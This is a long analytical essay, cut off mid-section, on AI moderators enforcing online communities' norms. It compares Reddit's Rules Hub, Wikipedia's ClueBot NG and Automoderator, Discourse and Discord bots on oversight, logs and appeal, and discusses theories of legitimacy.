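# Legitimacy and appeal when AI agents enforce a community's own norms

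## Community norms and the people who enforce them

An online community is a group of people who post and reply in a shared space, such as a subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit), a server on the chat service Discord, or a Wikipedia project. Each community has norms, or shared expectations about how members should behave, and these often go well beyond what the law or the hosting company requires. For example, members may expect long, careful answers in a history forum but not in a joke forum. The people who enforce these norms are mostly volunteer moderators, members who can remove posts and suspend or ban others in one community.

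Since 2025, communities have begun to pass some of the work of enforcing their norms to AI moderators. An AI moderator is a system built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that judges posts against a community's norms and may act on its judgement. Its use raises the questions of why members should accept its decisions (legitimacy) and what they can do when a decision is wrong (appeal). The answers to both depend on what the system is enforcing, and norms are harder to define than the word "rules" suggests.

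### Three layers of rule

The platform, meaning the company or foundation that hosts the communities, sets the outer limits. On Reddit, paid administrators do this through a user agreement and a content policy that bind every subreddit. *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* (Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) reports that the policy then prohibited illegal content, incitement to violence, harassment, publishing private information, deceptive impersonation and spam. The user agreement let subreddits make and enforce any rules that did not conflict with it. The company can also close a community, as it did with five subreddits in June 2015 over the harassment of individuals.

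Within those limits, volunteer moderators write and enforce their own subreddit's rules, with latitude that *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) describes as enormous. For example, r/Minecraft, a forum for the video game, has a rule titled "Keep self-promotion to a minimum", and the rule's longer text lets moderators decide how much is excessive.

Ordinary members make up the third layer. They cannot remove anyone else's posts, but they can vote on them, reply to them and report those they object to, and norms develop from these interactions. Members also wrote Reddiquette, an informal list of 56 dos and don'ts for the whole site. Fiesler and colleagues found that subreddits referred to it far more often than to the company's official policies.

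These layers can conflict, as they do on r/AskHistorians, where people ask experts about history. Gilbert (2026) writes about the subreddit in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, both as a researcher of online communities and as one of its moderators. Reddit's ranking system favours comments that collect votes early, which puts good answers at a disadvantage because they take time to write. So the moderators remove everything that is not an in-depth answer, including short quips, jokes, bare links and advice to "just google it". Most of those comments break no platform policy, and members may well have upvoted them.

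Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, describe a Discord server for people interested in unidentified flying objects, where moderators enforced the rules more loosely. The research team, from Google's Jigsaw unit and the consultancy ReD Associates, spent two to four hours with each of 39 moderators and members from 13 communities on five platforms. The server's posted rules clearly banned personal attacks, spamming, religion and politics. But the moderators had also opened a "conflict-resolution" channel where they let members flood the chat and call each other names, often for hours. They still removed racist slurs, stereotypes and bullying there, so the posted rules alone would not have shown what the channel allowed. All 13 communities had some outlet of this kind, such as the subreddit that banned self-promotion except on "Promo Fridays".

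### Written rules and unwritten norms

A written rule is a norm that the moderators have published. An unwritten norm exists only in practice, in members' reactions and past decisions. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, treat the boundary between the two as fluid, because moderators sometimes enforce a norm behind the scenes before making it a written rule. Until then, members have to learn the norm by reading the forum, watching votes and replies, and dealing with the moderators.

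Take the comment "thank you so much for sharing this". Statistical models that Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained on past removals predicted that moderators would take it down in r/pics, r/videos and r/AskReddit, and that most other large subreddits would leave it up. The likely reason is that thanks are pleasant for the person who receives them and clutter for the thousands who are trying to follow the thread. A newcomer would struggle to learn this from the rules. *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (2026) puts r/pics among the permissive subreddits, with almost no rules on commenting beyond Reddiquette. (The removals date from 2016 and 2017, so the practice may have changed since.)

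Phrases such as "should I use" and "thinking about starting" are unsurprising in r/fantasyfootball, where people pick imaginary teams of real players. But they strongly predict removal there, according to *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), which trained models on moderators' past decisions. The moderators may want such questions kept to particular threads, but this is a guess because the data did not record where each comment appeared.

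Sometimes a moderator's decision depends on who is speaking. Abonizio and colleagues describe a case in a subreddit about gender and identity, where a member posted a long personal story that included the words "I'm a real woman". The phrase could have affirmed the writer's own identity or disparaged trans women, and the text alone could not settle which. A moderator looked up the writer's history, found activity in anti-trans forums, deleted the comment, and removed the writer from the subreddit.

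### How rules and norms vary across Reddit

Fiesler and colleagues made the first large survey of written rules. In late 2016 they drew 1,000 subreddits at random from 10,000 active ones, read every rule by hand and sorted the 3,789 they found into 24 types, such as spam, harassment and formatting. Only 523 of the subreddits had any rules, with an average of about seven each. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, and applied it to the descriptions of 100,000 subreddits. About a quarter (23,752) appeared to have rules. The share was lower because the larger sample included many forums with little activity, and activity was the best predictor of whether a subreddit had rules.

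A subreddit's size and age had almost no relationship to which rules it had. Subject mattered more. Art forums tended to have rules about formatting and copyright, and politics forums about hate speech and trolling, though the team thought its sample was too small for firm claims about this. Moderators rarely copied rules from one another. Of the 69,237 rules the team extracted from the larger sample, 5.3% appeared word for word in more than one subreddit. Of the 523 subreddits with rules, 228 mentioned no consequences for breaking them, which leaves a member whose post disappears with little information about what happened.

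Chandrasekharan and colleagues used removed comments, rather than written rules, to infer which norms Reddit moderators enforce. They recorded comments as people posted them between May 2016 and March 2017, checked a day later which ones moderators had taken down, and kept 2.8 million removals from 100 subreddits. For each subreddit, they trained a separate classifier on its removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. They then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers to estimate whether each subreddit's moderators would have removed it too. Finally, they grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree, sorted the comments into topics, and had three people name the norm behind each topic.

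This gave eight "macro" norms (on which at least 96 of the 100 classifiers agreed), 21 "meso" norms shared by groups of subreddits, and 15 "micro" norms specific to single subreddits. Racist and homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs and personal attacks broke macro norms. So did abusing or criticising moderators, and much of that criticism came from members unhappy about removals or the lack of a formal way to escalate a complaint. r/askscience, for example, had a micro norm against high-school science theories.

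The broad pattern is believable, but the details are less certain. For most of these comments, a classifier predicted how moderators in r/pics would have ruled. The classifiers averaged 71.4% on F1, a score that penalises both missed removals and false alarms. The three annotators could not name a norm for 32 of the 100 topics, and the data mixed removals by people with removals by automated filters. Some of the finer norms, such as one against "excessive hedging" across 43 subreddits, look more like quirks of word statistics than norms a moderator would recognise.

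Communities also change their rules. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, used archived web pages to track 67,545 rules from 2018 to 2023 in 5,225 communities, which together accounted for about two thirds of Reddit's activity. Communities kept the same set of rules for 378 days on average. When moderators added a rule, members' public comments about how the community was run became more positive, but the improvement typically faded after about six months. The changes are often modest. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) reports that the largest group of subreddits adopted a norm against harassment early and rarely moved away from basic civility afterwards.

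### What volunteer moderators do

Removing posts is the most visible part of a moderator's job. Abonizio and colleagues call it "shielding" and distinguish it from "shepherding", which is coaching members and shaping the community's culture. On one small Discord server, they watched a moderator take down a long-standing member's petition because it broke a rule on solicitation, then add a comment explaining the rule's purpose. Later in the same session, two regulars began to fight, and the moderator temporarily muted both and messaged each privately to find out what had happened. Many moderators found shepherding the most meaningful part of their work but had little time to do it.

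Growth makes norms harder to enforce. The moderators of one subreddit told researchers that membership had grown from 15 million to 20 million in about a month, and that people were commenting without reading the rules. Most of the newcomers who broke the rules meant no harm. The moderators responded by pinning explanations of the norms, creating an introduction for new members and restricting some threads to people who had been active for a while.

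Even a single removal can take some work, since moderators, who are unpaid, often read the surrounding thread and the writer's history before they decide. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that volunteer moderation on Reddit is worth at least $3.4 million a year. It also cites research on burnout among moderators, whom members criticise whichever way a decision goes.

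AI-written posts have added to moderators' work since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Gilbert's team at r/AskHistorians used to judge whether an answer showed expertise, and now must also judge whether a person wrote it. Members accuse one another of being bots or using them, and the accused are often real experts, including a famous historian who had taken part for years. The moderators remove public accusations, but they have sometimes mistaken real people for bots and banned them. Their policy allows appeals, but Gilbert has still seen people withdraw from the community after a false accusation, and notes that the accused are often people still learning English or people with disabilities.

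### From keyword filters to language models

Moderators have long used software to keep up. The best-known tool is AutoModerator, a filter that acts on set words, patterns or account properties. Reddit built it into the site in 2015, according to *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024). A moderator might set it to catch a list of slurs, or to reject any post that does not link directly to an image. Some teams let it remove whatever it catches, and others use it to flag posts for human review. It is quick and predictable, but it cannot interpret what a sentence means. Trained classifiers went somewhat beyond fixed lists. Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017 to score comments for qualities such as toxicity, but users complained that its general-purpose scores missed the harms particular to their own communities.

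The obvious remedy was a classifier for each community, and Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019) released more than two million removed comments with *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* to help people build better classifiers. But such classifiers need a long record of past removals. Excluding subreddits that had fewer than 5,000 removals or were not in English reduced the dataset from 41,097 subreddits to 100. Large language models don't need such a record, because a moderator can describe a norm in ordinary words and the model can apply the description to a new post. Jigsaw built a tool that works this way with Google's Gemini models. *Reddit lance un hub IA pour aider les modérateurs* (Loupia, 2026) reported that Reddit opened its own tool, Rules Hub, to all newly created communities in August 2026.

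Automated tools did a large share of moderation work before language models arrived. Alipour and colleagues studied public moderation logs from 24 subreddits up to November 2022 and found that bots made 44.1% of the 4.27 million approvals and removals. Those subreddits had chosen to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so the figure may not hold for Reddit as a whole.

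## AI moderators in use and who controls them

AutoModerator, the keyword filter that most large subreddits use, began outside Reddit's control. Chad Birch, a volunteer moderator, wrote it in 2012 and ran it through Reddit's API (application programming interface), which lets outside software read the site and act on it. Reddit later hired Birch and built the filter into the site. In 2019, the Georgia Tech PhD student Shagun Jhaver and three colleagues interviewed 16 moderators of popular subreddits such as r/politics and r/space. All of those subreddits relied on AutoModerator, MIT Technology Review reported.

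Reddit has built a replacement meant to do much of this work with a language model. Moderators still hold many, but not all, of the controls.

### How Rules Hub works

Reddit announced the wider release of Rules Hub on 5 August 2026 in r/modnews, its subreddit for telling moderators about new tools. Horne (2026) writes in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* that the system uses large language models to judge whether a post or comment breaks the "intent" of a subreddit's rule. Unlike AutoModerator, Rules Hub is supposed to catch posts that break a rule in words moderators haven't listed, and to allow posts that use a listed word innocently.

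Moderators still write the rules, and they choose which ones the system enforces. For instance, a team could have the system enforce a ban on spoilers and leave people to judge civility.

Moderators also decide what happens when the system finds a violation. On Reddit, they can have it send the post to the queue, filter it or remove it. AutoModerator has similar options. If Rules Hub follows the same conventions, a queued post stays visible while it waits for review, and a filtered post is visible only to moderators until they review it. A removed post doesn't wait for review, so it stays down unless someone goes looking for it.

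The choice matters most when the volunteers are asleep or busy. If the system flags a harmless post at midnight and the first moderator logs on at eight, the author loses nothing under the queue setting. Under the filter setting, the post is hidden for its first eight hours, which may be most of its useful life on Reddit. Under the remove setting, the post can stay down until the author complains or a moderator happens to check.

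Moderators can test a rule on older posts before switching it on. This is a sensible safeguard, but it helps least in new subreddits, which got the tool first. They have hardly any older posts, and the ones they have probably come from their founders, who know the rules.

Once a rule is running, moderators can read logs of why the system acted, along with what Reddit calls "insights" into how the rules are performing. Reddit's description, quoted by Social Media Today, does not say whether members can see these logs.

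Rules Hub gives moderators less control over how their rules are interpreted than AutoModerator does. Someone who writes a keyword filter can, at least in principle, work out what it will catch. With Rules Hub, moderators control the wording of a rule, but a model supplied by Reddit interprets it. For example, r/Minecraft has a rule to keep self-promotion "to a minimum". Its moderators used to decide how much was too much, but if they turn on automatic removal, the model decides. If Reddit then switches to a newer model, the same rule could catch different posts even though nobody in the community has changed its wording.

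Social Media Today expects more wrongful removals as moderators step back from assessing posts directly, but is reassured by Reddit's statement that human oversight will stay high. That statement is hard to reconcile with the remove setting, which Horne describes as letting the model remove posts without human intervention. The amount of oversight will depend on which setting each team picks, and a team that adopts the tool because it is overworked has an obvious reason to pick the one that creates the least work.

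### The rollout so far

Horne reports that volunteers in over 700 subreddits tested Rules Hub for several months before its release. Some belonged to the Mod Council, a group that Reddit consults about new features. Reddit has over 100,000 communities, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), so the pilot reached fewer than one in a hundred. Moderators who agree to test a company's tools are probably more willing than most to write clear rules and check the results.

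Every subreddit created since 5 August has had access to Rules Hub, which is optional. Reddit expected a wider release later in 2026 but acknowledged that the tool was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Those communities have the heaviest workload, and a mistaken rule there would affect the most people.

Starting with new subreddits is the cautious choice, since there are no existing arrangements to break. But it also means that a founder can switch on an AI moderator before the community has any members to ask. People who join later will find it already there, enforcing rules that they had no part in writing. (That last part is true of most subreddits with human moderators too.)

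News reports disagreed about what will happen to AutoModerator. Stuff (2026) reported that Rules Hub replaces it. The Next Web reported, more carefully, that Rules Hub will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement jobs with help from two other systems, and that AutoModerator's other functions will stay. Reddit promised not to change any community's existing enforcement until it had tested the replacements and proven them "in partnership with moderators". This is a real commitment, but it does not give moderators a veto. Reddit may consider the replacement proven even if moderators think it performs worse in their subreddit.

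One of the two other systems is Safety Filters, which Reddit runs and moderators can turn on to catch problems such as harassment and ban evasion. The other, Post & Comment Guidance, works before anything is posted. PiunikaWeb (2026) described a March update that lets it check links against the community's rules while a member is still writing, so the member gets a warning instead of a removal. It could also scan the titles of image posts, but not yet the images. Of all these tools, Post & Comment Guidance seems the easiest for members to accept, because they can still fix a post after a warning.

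Reddit hopes that better tools will also let communities rely less on karma (a score based on other people's votes) and account age. Many subreddits block accounts that fall below a minimum on either, mainly to keep out spam. Reddit calls these thresholds "invisible barriers" for newcomers, and they do shut out honest new users along with spammers. But moderators choose the thresholds and can change them. A subreddit that replaces them with automatic detection depends more on systems that Reddit designs and adjusts.

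Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, set out his vision for the site's communities in October 2026 at Mod World, the company's event for moderators. *At Mod World, Reddit’s CEO Gave Brands Reasons To Build Communities* (Csutoras, 2026) treats that vision as a stronger reason for companies to start their own subreddits. A company that starts one now gets Rules Hub from the first day. It could, for example, write a rule against "negativity" and have a model remove customers' complaints around the clock. The tool enforces the rules of whoever moderates the subreddit, whether or not the members would have chosen them.

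### Bots on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers have run automated enforcement for much longer, with more public checks. On the English Wikipedia, anyone who wants to run a bot that edits articles normally has to file a public request describing the task. Other editors can comment on the request while the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, examines it. The group usually allows a short trial, limited to a certain number of edits or days, and reviews the bot's edits before deciding. Approval covers only the task in the request, so the operator has to file a new request for a substantially different task. Any administrator (an editor given extra powers by the community) can block a bot that misbehaves.

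ClueBot NG gained approval through this process in 2010. It looks for vandalism in new edits and undoes what it finds, often within seconds. It uses an older kind of neural network than a language model, trained on edits that people had labelled as vandalism or as constructive. The network scores each edit, and the bot undoes those that score above a cut-off.

The people who run the bot have published how they chose the cut-off, so other editors could object. The original setting wrongly undid at most 0.25% of good edits and caught about 55% of vandalism. They later lowered the limit to 0.1%, which reduced the share of vandalism caught to about 40%, accepting a good deal more vandalism to spare some innocent editors. A moderator using Rules Hub makes a similar choice between the queue and automatic removal, but that choice is closer to a guess without a figure for how often the system gets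 that rule wrong.

When ClueBot NG undoes an edit on Wikipedia, it leaves the editor a message with a link for reporting a false positive, and volunteers review the reports. The editor doesn't have to wait for the review, because almost anyone can restore the edit. Wikipedia also keeps old versions of its pages, so readers can usually see what the bot removed. On Reddit, other members can't see a post after it's removed.

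Automoderator is Wikipedia's closest equivalent to Rules Hub, because it also comes from the platform. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts Wikipedia, built it mainly for language editions that had no equivalent of ClueBot NG. The Turkish Wikipedia was an early adopter in 2024. The foundation provides a model that estimates how likely an edit is to need undoing. Each edition's community decides whether to use Automoderator, and local administrators set how cautious it is and where people report mistakes, using a settings page with a public history of changes.

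Both Wikipedia tools handle easier cases than Rules Hub does. They target edits that nearly every editor would undo, such as swear words pasted into a biography, and local administrators can't set Automoderator to enforce a contested norm about tone or relevance. Wikipedia's openness also depends on having enough people, and a new subreddit run by three friends couldn't staff an approvals panel like the English edition's.

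### Tools that communities install themselves

Discourse is open-source forum software, so a community can run it on its own server. Its AI plugin lets an administrator choose a language model, write instructions for judging posts in ordinary language, and set the resulting action, such as flagging a post for review, hiding it or sending a standard reply. A forum with the technical skill can also host the model itself. Administrators answer to no platform, apart from the terms of any commercial model or hosting service they use. This may not leave members better off, since they have nobody to appeal to if the administrators themselves are the problem.

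On Discord, the people who manage a server can add a bot written by someone else and give it specific powers, such as deleting messages or temporarily silencing members. They can remove it in seconds, but while it is there, they depend on a developer they may not know, who can change the bot's code and may be able to read what members write.

Discord also keeps some control. Since 2022 it has required developers to get permission before a bot in 100 or more servers can read message content generally. A bot made for a single server doesn't need this approval, so a small community with one capable programmer can build its own AI moderator.

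### Who holds which power

The table compares these systems on the powers that matter to a member whose post has disappeared.

| System | Who appoints the agent? | Who writes its instructions? | Who sees its log? | Who can reverse it? | Who can switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules Hub (Reddit) | Moderators, once Reddit has made it available to them | Moderators write the rules; Reddit supplies the model that reads them | Moderators | Moderators | Moderators in their own subreddit; Reddit everywhere |
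| ClueBot NG (English Wikipedia) | The Bot Approvals Group, after a public request and trial | Its volunteer operators, through code, training examples and the cut-off | Anyone | Almost any editor | Its operators or any administrator |
| Automoderator (Wikipedia) | Each language edition's community | The Wikimedia Foundation supplies the model; local administrators set its caution | Anyone | Almost any editor | Local administrators or the foundation |
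| AI plugin (Discourse) | The forum's administrators | The forum's administrators | The forum's staff | The forum's staff | The forum's administrators |
| Outside bot (Discord) | The server's managers | The bot's developer, with some settings for the managers | Usually the server's moderators, if the bot keeps a log | Moderators can lift a ban, but nobody can restore a deleted message | The server's managers, the developer or Discord |

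Moderators can turn Rules Hub off, and the threat of losing users gives Reddit a reason to listen to complaints. Members have no such power on Reddit, Discourse or Discord.

Access to the log may matter even more. A member whose post is removed knows only about that removal. If the model has misapplied a rule and removed fifty similar posts, only someone with the log can see the pattern. On Reddit that is a moderator, who may have adopted the tool to spend less time checking posts. On Wikipedia, anyone can go through a bot's edits and count its mistakes.

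### Running an agent of one's own on Reddit

A subreddit that dislikes Rules Hub could, in principle, do what Birch did and build something else. Reddit is making this harder.

Reddit first tightened access in 2023, when it began charging heavy users of its API. Christian Selig, who developed the popular app Apollo, estimated that Apollo would owe about $20 million a year and announced that it would close. Reddit said that 98% of apps would keep free access, as would moderator tools and bots (Fortune, 2023). Some moderators weren't reassured, because they moderated through the apps that were shutting down.

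Reddit's announcement of August 2026 goes further. The Next Web reports that Reddit will gradually restrict new requests for API access and that third-party apps must move to its Developer Platform. Reddit has set up a $1 million programme to help developers with the move. The main targets appear to be scrapers, programs that copy posts in bulk, often to supply AI companies. Social Media Today describes the restrictions as a way to protect the value of Reddit's data, and moderators' bots seem to be affected by a dispute that isn't about moderation.

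Under the old arrangement, a moderator with some programming skill could run a bot on a home computer, connect it to any language model and publish its decisions for members to read. Reddit could cut the bot off by banning its account or withdrawing its access, but it didn't host the bot or control which model it used. Apps on the Developer Platform run on Reddit's servers, and Reddit reviews them before their makers can offer them to communities generally. A community can still have its own agent there, but only if Reddit is willing to approve it and keep it running.

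The move has advantages for moderators. Volunteers' bots often stop working when the only person who understands them loses interest or stops paying for the server, and hosting by Reddit removes part of that problem. A review may also catch a bot that misuses members' data. The new policy does not clearly break the 2023 promise, which was about price, because a moderation bot can remain free to run even if it has to move.

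Even so, it weakens communities' bargaining position. If a subreddit could easily replace Rules Hub with its own tool, Reddit would have to keep Rules Hub good enough to compete. The remaining threat is to leave Reddit, and the events of 2023 suggest that this threat is weak. *Reddit Rehab*, a study of people who used Apollo and similar apps, found that 22% of them left for good after the apps shut down. Of those who had openly threatened to leave, 45% did. Yet the study found no discernible effect on activity across the site. Losing moderators might hurt Reddit more than losing the same number of ordinary users, but the site-wide result gives it little reason to worry.

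The restrictions also make it harder for outsiders to check AI moderators. The method that Chandrasekharan and colleagues used to detect removed comments would give an independent count of what Rules Hub removes, but it needs the kind of bulk access that Reddit is closing off. Reddit also plans to hide more content from people who are not logged in. Moderators could fill part of the gap by making their logs public, as the 24 subreddits in the study by Alipour and colleagues did.

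## What would make an AI moderator's authority legitimate

Moderators can switch Rules Hub on and Reddit can switch it off, but control over an enforcer doesn't by itself give them the right to use it. A volunteer who removes a post needs some answer when its author asks "who are you to decide?", and so does whoever appoints an AI moderator.

"Legitimate" can mean two things. An enforcer has justified legitimacy if it has a real right to enforce, whatever people think, and perceived legitimacy if members believe it has that right. Surveys and experiments can measure only perceived legitimacy. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) draws this distinction before measuring what people believe. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the word only for the beliefs of people who live under an authority.

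Members can be wrong about whether an AI moderator's authority is legitimate. Suppose a model on a company's subreddit deletes customers' complaints under a rule against "negativity". Other members see only a friendly forum with little spam, and most would probably say in a survey that the moderators do a fair job, though the company has done nothing to earn that opinion. A support group, on the other hand, might debate an AI moderator for a month, vote to adopt it and have people check every removal, then lose its members' trust over one widely shared mistake. The mistake is a good reason to fix the tool, but it hardly shows that the group had no right to use it.

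Perceived legitimacy still matters a lot in practice. Pan and colleagues cite research showing that people who regard an institution as legitimate cooperate with it more and tolerate decisions they dislike. Their example is the US Supreme Court, which settled the disputed presidential election of 2000 without measurable damage to its standing. A subreddit's moderators have far less power to enforce their decisions, since someone they ban can often return under a new name.

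### Consent and the freedom to leave

Joining a subreddit is voluntary, so a person who reads the rules, sees a notice that a model enforces them and joins anyway has arguably agreed to the arrangement. This is the simplest defence of an AI moderator's authority, and it works fairly well for a hobby forum with several alternatives.

Consent gives a moderator less legitimacy if people don't know what they are agreeing to. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, notes that users of large platforms often discover a rule by breaking it. Community members may know their rules better, but not by much. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, surveyed 798 members of a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The survey mixed the subreddit's five commenting rules with five from other forums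 and asked members to pick out the real ones. On average, 82% recognised each real rule and 30% wrongly picked each false one. Only 13% got all ten right.

Those were written rules, which members could at least have looked up. It is harder for them to agree in advance to how a model will apply a rule. If the rule is to keep self-promotion "to a minimum", even the moderators won't know how much the model will allow until they have seen it applied.

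Staying in a community is also weak evidence of consent if leaving is hard. David Hume made this objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by living under it. He argued that one might as well say a man carried onto a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Leaving a subreddit is much easier, but people leave behind friends and a reputation, and someone with a rare disease may find only one active forum for it. A member who joined years before the moderators adopted an AI system never agreed to that system.

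The freedom to leave can help even where consent is doubtful, because it gives moderators a reason to behave well. *Admins, Mods, and Benevolent Dictators for Life*, an essay by the media scholar Nathan Schneider, describes competition between communities as the main check on the people who run them. Shared AI tools could weaken that check. If a member leaves one subreddit because Rules Hub keeps misreading sarcasm, the rival subreddit may well use Rules Hub too, with different rules but the same model.

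Moderators may also fail to notice that people are leaving, because a newcomer who gives up after a bot undoes their first edit probably won't file a complaint. Gonçalves et al. cite a 2012 study of Wikipedia by Halfaker and colleagues, which concluded that algorithmic moderation tools were one likely cause of falling participation.

### Self-rule

Members have a better reason to accept a rule if they helped make it and chose who enforces it. For an AI moderator, this would mean letting members decide whether to adopt it, which norms it enforces and when to remove it. Wikipedia's public approval process for bots comes closest to this. Most subreddits have nothing like it, although some moderators hold polls or discussions before changing a rule.

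Language models could make this kind of participation easier, because few members can read AutoModerator's code but most can read an instruction in plain English and object to it. Abiri recommends making rules for AI in places that people already treat as authoritative. In a subreddit, that might be the thread where moderators usually announce and discuss rule changes. Having members approve instructions there would be a modest step, since they wouldn't know exactly how the model would apply the wording.

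It is also unclear who counts as a member. A subreddit may have millions of subscribers who rarely visit and a few hundred regulars who write nearly everything worth reading. A vote of all subscribers could turn the subreddit into something the regulars no longer want. Koshy and colleagues point out that moderators of a fast-growing forum may reasonably put long-standing members ahead of newcomers.

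Some communities would lose their purpose under majority rule. On r/AskHistorians, for example, readers might well vote to keep the popular jokes and short answers that moderators now remove. Someone who goes there for careful answers has a reason to accept the moderators' authority even though nobody elected them. The same reason could apply to an AI moderator that protected the forum's purpose, but not to one that enforced the founder's personal dislikes.

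### Fair procedure

People care about how an authority treats them as well as whether they win. Tom Tyler, a professor of law and psychology, developed this idea of procedural justice through research on people's dealings with legal authorities. In Tyler's account, people are more willing to accept a decision if they can give their side (voice) and if the decision-maker applies the rules evenly (neutrality), treats them with respect, and seems to have trustworthy motives. These findings are about perceived legitimacy, but fair procedure plausibly adds to justified legitimacy too, because listening to someone before punishing them helps avoid mistakes and is a decent way to treat a person.

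An AI moderator could do well at giving members a voice. It could ask a member at any hour what an ambiguous comment meant before removing it, which few volunteers have time to do. Asking is only worthwhile if the answer can change the decision. But if every plausible answer does, members will soon learn to give one whether or not it is true.

An AI moderator can be consistently unfair even without the grudges and friendships that might bias a volunteer. If it tends to classify one group's slang as abuse, using the same instructions for everyone won't help, and members who don't use that slang may never notice.

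A language model can write a courteous removal notice as easily as a rude one, so members may see its courtesy as weaker evidence of respect than a volunteer's.

Trustworthy motives are the hardest part of Tyler's account to apply. A model probably does not have motives in the relevant sense, so members have to judge the people behind it. On Reddit, these are the moderators who chose the rules and the company that supplies the model. Members may have watched a moderator help people for years, which is good evidence of that moderator's motives. They have much less evidence about the company, whose interests include advertising and growth.

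Appeals can make up for some weaknesses in the original decision, but even an excellent procedure can't justify the moderator's power or the rules it enforces. Abiri cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who argues that companies can adopt fair procedures without gaining the consent of the people they govern. In Abiri's view, a body like the Oversight Board, which Facebook's owner, Meta, created to review its moderation decisions, can help justify how a company moderates, but not why it should have so much power over public speech. Similarly, the company subreddit that bans negativity could answer every appeal promptly and politely and still have no good reason to delete customers' complaints.

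### Accurate judgement

An AI moderator might earn its authority by being right. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz applied a version of this idea to authorities in general. Roughly, he held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than following their own judgement would. Forum members have good reason to avoid posting spam and abuse, so if a model identifies them more reliably than members do, perhaps members should defer to it.

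This explains why a very inaccurate moderator has little claim to authority. But accuracy doesn't seem to be enough. A member who can spot every spam post still has no right to ban people from someone else's forum. Abiri makes a similar point about AI in general, arguing that even a perfectly benevolent system could face a crisis of legitimacy because people also ask by what right it governs them.

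Accuracy is also hard to define if people disagree about the right answer. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024) tested six openly available language models on more than 50,000 posts from hundreds of servers on Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run communities. Expert raters found the models' assessments of whether posts followed the servers' published rules close to their own. That is encouraging, but raters from outside a community can make the same mistakes about it as a model.

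In *Content Moderation by LLM*, Huang (2024) argues that researchers have focused too much on accuracy. They usually test a model by comparing its decisions with human ones, but humans often disagree with each other. Huang points to the US Supreme Court, where at least one justice dissented in 26 of the 43 free-speech cases decided in the 20 years to June 2024. An average accuracy score also doesn't show who the errors harm. A system that is right 99.99% of the time would still be worrying if most of its mistakes affected gay and transgender users or a racial minority.

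Huang's alternative is to judge moderation by its legitimacy and to use different tests for easy and hard cases. In an easy case, the post clearly breaks a rule or clearly doesn't, and what matters is a correct and quick decision by a system that is open about how it works. A case can be hard for several reasons:

- **The context is unclear.** "William is such a Cheesehead" is affectionate if William supports the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, but a Dutch reader may recognise a wartime slur.
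- **The rule is vague.** Meta banned "praise" and "support" for dangerous people without explaining what either word covered.
- **Two rules or values conflict.** Facebook removed a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack under its ban on child nudity, then restored it because of its historical importance.
- **The rule's wording gives a bad result.** Facebook removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board agreed that the comment broke the rule, but overturned the removal because it conflicted with Facebook's own values and with human rights law.

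Huang thinks legitimacy in hard cases comes from good reasons and from letting users take part in the process. Human experts should therefore decide these cases, while language models sort the hard cases from the easy ones, supply background information, draft explanations and help users respond.

This is a useful correction to research that reports a single accuracy score, but it plays down accuracy too much in hard cases. Whoever called William a Cheesehead meant something by it. If a moderator wrongly takes it for a slur and bans the speaker, a thoughtful explanation doesn't make the ban correct. Some hard cases have no agreed answer, but accuracy still matters a great deal when there is an answer and it is difficult to find.

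Huang also had large platforms in mind, and easy cases are harder to tell from hard ones in a small community. The comment "Thank you so much for sharing this" looks like an easy case to anyone who doesn't know that r/pics moderators would probably remove it. An AI moderator could make the same mistake with complete confidence. Huang's concerns about speed and cost, which were reasons to keep language models away from the many easy cases, have quickly become outdated. Reddit has since offered a language-model moderator to every new subreddit.

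### Can moderators pass on their authority?

Someone defending Rules Hub could say that it doesn't need any authority of its own. A subreddit's moderators already have the authority to enforce its norms, and they may recruit other moderators and use software such as AutoModerator. An AI moderator is one more helper that works from their rules, and they can overrule or dismiss it. Its decisions are therefore their decisions, and anyone who accepts the moderators should accept the AI.

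This argument explains why few people demand a separate justification for a keyword filter. If moderators list a slur and the filter removes a comment containing it, they have in effect made that decision in advance. A language model has to fill in much more. To enforce a limit on self-promotion, for example, it must decide whether a link at the end of a helpful answer counts and whether a free project is different from a paid one. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "rules by the millions", a vast network of tiny rules that escapes ordinary oversight. The moderators never approved these rules and couldn't list them if a member asked.

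New human moderators have to interpret rules, just as an AI system does. Members generally accept that an existing team can appoint them, even though nobody approves each of their judgements in advance. The same argument supports appointing an AI moderator, provided the team treats it as a sensible team treats a recruit, by choosing one that knows the community, checking its early decisions and taking responsibility for bad ones. Moderators who do this can reasonably claim that the system acts for them. If they turn on automatic removal and stop checking its decisions, members have much less reason to treat those decisions as the moderators' own.

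### Do moderators speak for members?

Even a well-supervised AI moderator can have no more authority than the human moderators it works for. On Reddit, whoever creates a subreddit becomes its first moderator and can appoint others, and members usually have no vote.

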